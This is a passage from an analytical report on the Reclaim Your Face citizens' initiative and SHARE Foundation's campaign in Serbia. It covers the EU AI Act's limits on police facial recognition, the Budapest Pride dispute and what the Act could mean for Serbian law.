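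Advertising does not seem to have been the main reason two of the six succeeded. Right2Water's signatures jumped after a German comedian featured it on television in January 2013, and it collected more than 1.2 million in Germany. Stop Vivisection, an initiative against animal testing, collected 690,000 in Italy, which Franzoso attributes to the country's strong animal rights movement, an MEP's support and media coverage of a scandal over mistreated dogs bred for experiments. Stop Vivisection declared only €23,651 in funding, while the other five declared between €140,000 and €392,000, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2022). Either campaign may still have bought some targeted advertisements, so the claim about all six is unproven but could be true.

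The campaign was short of money regardless of the advertising policy. By August 2021 Reclaim Your Face had declared €46,786 in funding, nearly all of it from EDRi. If the campaign had spent the whole sum on advertisements, it would have had about five cents for each of the 922,000 signatures it lacked.

Without advertising, the campaign relied on its partners to spread the word. It said they represented over half a million supporters. Even if all of them had been EU citizens and had signed, the initiative would have reached little more than half its target. The fast start and long decline suggest the coalition quickly signed up its keenest followers and then struggled to reach anyone else.

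Research on other initiatives supports this explanation. Franzoso finds that successful campaigns tend to build strong support in a few populous countries, while those that spread their resources across many countries struggle. *The European Citizens Initiative* (2024) argues that, in practice, only professionally run organisations, large coalitions and networks can manage a successful ECI. Reclaim Your Face had a large coalition but lacked money. Organisers told the Commission that large petition platforms, influencers and media coverage had also helped them.

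The campaign's subject may also have held it back. According to Friends of Europe's *European Citizens' Initiatives*, nearly all successful initiatives have had a strong moral theme, such as animal protection or minority rights, and technical policy issues rarely motivate enough people. A ban on facial recognition has a moral side, but Ella Jakubowska, who coordinated the campaign, spoke of having to translate "a quite heavy policy message" into something that affected people's daily lives. SHARE could do this in Belgrade by pointing to a camera on a particular street.

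### SHARE's supporters and the Serbian petition

Only EU nationals can sign an ECI, wherever they live. Serbians without EU citizenship therefore could not sign this one, even if they lived in the EU. EDRi called the rule unfair and asked the EU to accept signatures from all its residents. That change would have helped Serbians living in the EU, but not SHARE's supporters in Serbia.

SHARE publicised the initiative anyway and asked any readers with EU nationality to sign. It wrote in its article that a million signatures would force the European Parliament to put the ban on its agenda. In fact, the main obligation would have fallen on the Commission, which would have had to reply formally.

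People who could not sign the ECI could sign the Serbian petition "Don't film my face". It demanded a ban and called on the Interior Ministry to disclose how it had bought the Belgrade system, what the system had cost and how it was being used. According to BIZLife, the petition accused the police of violating the constitution by installing the system and cited the 1,001 cameras that volunteers had found by then. Its demands were more concrete than the ECI's because they concerned one system and one ministry.

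SHARE Foundation acknowledged that the petition had no formal influence on lawmakers. Its nearly 15,000 signatures, if all from Serbia, roughly equalled the ECI minimum of 14,805 for Czechia, Greece or Hungary. But adding them to the European total would have raised it only to about 93,000, so the exclusion of Serbian citizens did not decide the outcome.

### Was it a political success?

Reclaim Your Face ended the initiative with a celebration. It said it had influenced the EU's negotiations and that direct contact with supporters had helped make this the "most politically powerful ECI ever". It attributed the phrase to an unnamed insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society.

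The quotation is weak evidence because the campaign does not say who the insider was or how they compared this initiative with others. The committee also promotes citizens' initiatives and organises an annual conference about them, so its members have some reason to praise one that failed to reach its target. *The initiatives that did not reach the 1 million signature threshold*, published by the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, repeats the phrase with "perhaps" in front of it. The Commission set up the forum to support organisers, and the article cites the campaign's closing statement as its source, so it does not independently confirm the praise. Right2Water also has a strong claim to the same praise, since it reached a million signatures and contributed to a change in EU law.

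The broader argument that an initiative can have influence without a million signatures is more convincing. The letter to Reynders cited the first 43,500 signatures as evidence of public support less than three weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act. EDRi also told supporters that large numbers of signatures from a particular country could help persuade its undecided MEPs. The signatures could serve both purposes while the law was still being negotiated, but the official procedure was much slower. If the organisers had reached a million on the last day and everyone had used the full time allowed, the Commission's reply would not have been due until November 2023, two and a half years after it proposed the AI Act.

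Still, the campaign did aim to collect a million signatures. At the launch, EDRi's *ECI* said that a successful initiative would put a ban "firmly and inescapably" on the EU's official agenda and provide "irrefutable evidence" of what people in Europe wanted. The 78,092 signatures it collected were evidence that some people cared strongly about the issue, but not that most Europeans wanted a ban.

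## Did the campaign change the EU AI Act?

The campaign probably helped get the EU to consider banning live facial recognition by police, but the AI Act falls well short of the campaign's demands. The Act bans police from identifying people live in public spaces, with three exceptions that governments can adopt in national law, and it lets police search recordings under weaker rules. Data protection regulators, MEPs from several parties and the German government also wanted a stricter ban, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed. The Act does not bind Serbia, but if Serbia copied it, the Serbian police could gain the legal basis for facial recognition that they have lacked.

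### From the first draft to the final law

In spring 2021, while the Commission was still drafting the AI Act, 116 MEPs wrote to it supporting limits on AI that threatens fundamental rights. In the same period, 52 civil society organisations asked the justice commissioner for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. The Commission's proposal of 21 April went further than its White Paper and included a ban on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition.

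The ban on live identification was the weakest of the proposal's four bans. It covered only law enforcement, and it still let police use the technology to search for missing people, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes. A working document from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, lists the other three bans as "absolute": manipulation by subliminal techniques, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. Those bans had no exceptions and applied to selling a system as well as using it.

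In June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on automated recognition of people's gait, voice and other biometric signals in public spaces. The board brings together the national regulators, and the supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. By 2023 the board had softened its position, according to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, though it still called remote identification in public "highly undesirable".

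Parliament moved towards a full ban over the same period. In October 2021 it adopted a non-binding report against biometric mass surveillance. In May 2022 both MEPs leading its work on the Act supported a wider ban, and one of them, Dragoş Tudorache of the liberal Renew group, promised to table amendments himself. Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 would have banned all live remote identification in public spaces, by companies as well as police, and most identification from recordings.

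Parliament then had to agree a text with the Council. By November 2023 it was seriously considering allowing limited live use of remote biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere, as Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported. After three days of talks, the two sides reached a deal on 9 December that kept the exceptions for police. European Sources Online dates Parliament's formal approval to 13 March 2024 and the Council's to 21 May. Before the governments gave their final agreement, Austria objected in a written statement that the exceptions were "too far-reaching".

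In return, Parliament secured additional bans in the final Act on building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV, inferring people's emotions at work or in education, and using biometric data to deduce characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. The exception for suspects also became narrower. The Commission had proposed allowing live searches for suspects in 32 categories of crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, but the final law reduced this to 16 categories and raised the threshold to four years.

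### What police may do

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the final rule with examples. Police may not use live remote identification in a publicly accessible space, such as a street, station, shop or stadium, unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
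- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the 16 listed types of crime, which include murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery.

The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law adopting them. A state can adopt some or all of them, but it cannot add others. Even then, police may search only for particular people, within a limited time and area. They must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in a non-public section of an EU database.

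The rules for recordings are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Act classes this use as "high-risk", so it is lawful if police follow certain safeguards.

| | Live | On recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with conditions |
| Crimes for which police may seek a suspect | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
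| When police need authorisation | Before each use, or within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, but not for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| Who can authorise it | A court or an independent administrative authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions courts can review |

If the authority refuses permission, police must stop and delete the data. In either case, they may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based on a match alone.

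The exemption for first identifications matters because it covers an ordinary use of the technology, identifying a face that police have on video. Police need no authorisation if the identification is based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence". They still may not run untargeted searches of recordings with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

### A protest, live and on recordings

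Suppose a large demonstration takes place in an EU city where police have street cameras capable of facial recognition. The Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act does not prohibit installing these cameras. But police may not use live recognition to see who has come, or in case trouble breaks out. The Commission specifically rules out general security, crime prevention and overcrowding as reasons for scanning a street.

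A narrower search could be legal. If the country had adopted the third exception and police had good reason to expect a particular person wanted for armed robbery, a court could authorise a live search for that person. The Commission gives the similar example of a wanted drug trafficker expected at a festival.

The weaker rules apply once the crowd has gone home, because the guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place. Police who searched the footage while people were still in the square would probably be breaking the live ban, but they would not be if they waited until evening.

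The Commission describes such a case, in which someone organises a street protest without notifying the city, an offence punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of up to €8,000. The offence is far too minor to justify a live search, but the Act does not prohibit police from taking the organiser's image from street cameras and comparing it with photographs on social media. They might not even need authorisation if this counted as the first identification of a potential suspect.

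In a footnote, the Commission doubts that such a search would meet the strict necessity requirement in EU data protection law. It cites *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate to use facial recognition on a demonstrator who posed no risk to public order or transport safety. A protester's best defence against a search of recordings is therefore human rights and data protection law, which predates the AI Act. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) is subtitled "Much ado about nothing?", which is a fair question because the ban's force depends so much on when the search is done.

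### How far this meets the campaign's demand

The citizens' initiative asked for a ban that covered both companies and public bodies and made no exception for recordings. The Act's ban does not cover a shopping centre that uses live facial recognition on its own behalf to find shoplifters, although data protection law may forbid it. The Dutch regulator stopped a supermarket from doing this. EDRi reads the Act as treating all such private use as already prohibited, but the passage it relies on only records that national regulators have issued prohibition decisions. The Act also exempts national security and does not count border crossing points as public spaces.

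In *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), EDRi gave the coalition's verdict, calling the bans "full of holes" and repeating its warning that the law could become a "blueprint" for biometric mass surveillance, because no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public. EDRi's longer guide, *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024), is more positive about the default position, describing it as a win that live police use is automatically illegal wherever no national law permits it.

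The lawmakers defend their position in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. They accept that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from assembling. But they argue that a substantial public interest outweighs these risks when live identification is strictly necessary to serve it and the law narrowly defines the situations. The requirement that police look only for specific individuals is meant to prevent mass surveillance.

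This does not answer the campaign's main objection, that even a search for one person scans every passer-by. EDRi hopes to use the word "targeted" in the Act to argue that no search of a public space can be targeted, a view it attributes to the Italian data protection authority. The Commission's festival example suggests that such a search can be. However, the Act does not itself authorise any live search, so the "blueprint" is dangerous only if national parliaments use it.

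SHARE judged the Act less severely than EDRi did. In *EU AI Act and its implications for Serbia* (2023), published in the month of the deal, SHARE wrote that the Act left a "very limited, narrow possibility" for using such systems, with robust oversight. It worried mainly about what would happen to the same rules in a country with weaker courts.

### How much influence did the campaign have?

Reclaim Your Face has claimed credit at almost every stage. It said it had "managed to include in the draft a mention of a ban", and listed the regulators' call, Parliament's report and the lead MEPs' support among its EU-level successes. The timing is compatible with some influence, since the Commission proposed its partial ban five months after the campaign's launch. But 116 MEPs had also been pressing the Commission, and none of this shows which argument persuaded it.

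The claim that the campaign had influence is weakest for the data protection regulators. Advising on draft laws that affect personal data is part of their job, and they could have reached their conclusion without any campaign. Their opinion also gave MEPs an official judgment, which the campaign could not provide.

The case for influence is stronger in Parliament. Before the two lead MEPs announced their support, campaigners had met key MEPs, published several opinion articles and delivered an open letter from 53 organisations. The Greens also made a short documentary about facial recognition in Como that drew on the Italian campaign's work. This shows that campaigners had access and allies, though some of the MEPs may have needed little persuading.

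In Germany, the campaign's groups worked with more than 16 organisations and held over 14 events. In November 2021 the parties forming the new government agreed to "rule out" biometric recognition in public, which Reclaim Your Face called the strongest such commitment in Europe. EDRi later named Germany and Austria as the governments most vocal about the dangers of live identification during the negotiations. The Council still approved the exceptions, so persuading one large government was not enough to prevent them.

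An academic chapter, *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), offers some independent support. It credits NGOs including EDRi and Access Now, and EU bodies such as the data protection board, with an important role in protecting fundamental rights in the Act. Because it credits them as a group, it is poor evidence for the effect of any one of them.

The changes between the draft and the final law suggest where pressure worked. The three purposes for which police may use live biometric identification are much the same as in the 2021 draft, despite three years of campaigning against them. The ban on scraping faces is new, and coalition members had given lawmakers a concrete example of the practice. In May 2021, Privacy International, the Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis and the Austrian group noyb filed complaints in five countries against Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of a database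 of faces collected online. The Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022. The complaints may have influenced the ban as much as the petition did.

SHARE seems to have helped the campaign more by supplying a warning example, Belgrade, than by working on the text of the Act. Reclaim Your Face described the withdrawal of Serbia's 2021 police bill as a national win and did not mention SHARE among its successes at EU level. In the 2024 guide, EDRi thanked 11 organisations by name for long-running work on biometrics and the AI Act, including the Hermes Center and Bits of Freedom but not SHARE. The five MEPs who wrote to Serbia's interior minister about the cameras asked about Serbian policing and did not propose wording for the Act.

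### The ban in force, and Pride in Budapest

The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose penalties since August 2025. The Commission published its guidelines two days after the ban took effect. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice.

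In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, postponing the duties for many high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, Mondaq reported. The rules for searching recordings are among the duties of police forces that use high-risk systems, so they are almost certainly delayed too. EDRi argued in 2024 that such searches were effectively banned until member states updated their laws, but the Commission treats them as permitted in its guidelines. For now, the main EU limit on these searches is data protection law.

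The amendment also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. An unofficial copy of the amended article, also titled *Prohibited AI Practices*, shows that the amendment did not change the three exceptions for live identification.

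The first big public dispute over the ban concerned Hungary. In 2025 Viktor Orbán's government tried to stop the Budapest Pride parade and allowed police to use facial recognition even for minor offences, including taking part in the march. SHARE was an early signatory of AlgorithmWatch's petition *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now*. The petition called on the Commission to investigate and punish Hungary, and on member states to ban facial recognition in public spaces without exceptions.

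The petition argued that live recognition at the parade would violate the AI Act. This was correct, because attending a forbidden march is not one of the 16 listed crimes. If the police had instead photographed the crowd and searched for names the next day, the ban would not have applied, and opponents would have had to rely on the weaker rules and human rights law.

The parade went ahead on 28 June 2025 with the support of the city government, and thousands of people defied the national ban. The police chose not to prosecute participants, citing legal uncertainty, which left open whether Hungary's law was compatible with the Act. The petition collected 51,799 signatures, about two-thirds as many as the citizens' initiative had gathered across the EU.

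Orbán lost power in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026) reported that the new parliamentary majority voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove anti-LGBT provisions from a 2021 child protection law. Those provisions restricted what children could see, and repealing them does not by itself stop the police from using facial recognition.

### What the Act means for Serbia

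The Act does not stop European companies from selling facial recognition to Serbia. Its ban on live identification covers only police use of such systems, not their manufacture or sale, and the Act contains no export ban. An export ban might have affected the Serbian Interior Ministry's attempt to buy the Swedish program Griffeye, but it would not have stopped the purchases from Huawei, NtechLab or NEC, which are based outside the EU.

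The Act is more likely to reach Serbia through the accession process, since a candidate country has to bring its laws into line with the EU's. This could both help and hurt SHARE's cause, because a copy of the Act would make live identification by police illegal by default but would also give the government a list of exceptions that the EU had already approved. The government had no such European model to cite for the police bills it withdrew.

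In its 2023 brief, SHARE argued that the safeguards would not work in Serbia because they depend on independent courts and regulators. Authorisation by a judge is a strong protection only if the police cannot get the data without it and the judge is free to refuse. SHARE gave the example of telecommunications, where Serbian law sets out a formal procedure for the police and security services to obtain stored data about people's calls and messages. Data from the commissioner showed that authorities had been accessing it directly in the operators' systems. SHARE therefore wanted biometric surveillance to remain banned in Serbia until its institutions could guarantee limited and proportionate use.

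Serbia has been preparing its own AI law. A government working group was expected to finish the draft by mid-2025, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), but the work has taken longer. NALED, a business association in the group, describes the proposed law as Serbia's first binding framework for developing, using and overseeing AI. If the law copies the EU's ban along with its exceptions, SHARE will face the argument that Serbia is only doing what the EU allows.

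A second bill may matter just as much. Mijatovic reports in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law* that the Justice Ministry published a new draft Law on Personal Data Protection on 30 July 2026, with 175 articles instead of 102 and new rules on video surveillance and biometric identification. The commissioner rejected the ministry's assessments of the Belgrade cameras under the existing law, so a change to its biometric rules could weaken or strengthen SHARE's legal position even if the police law never mentions facial recognition.
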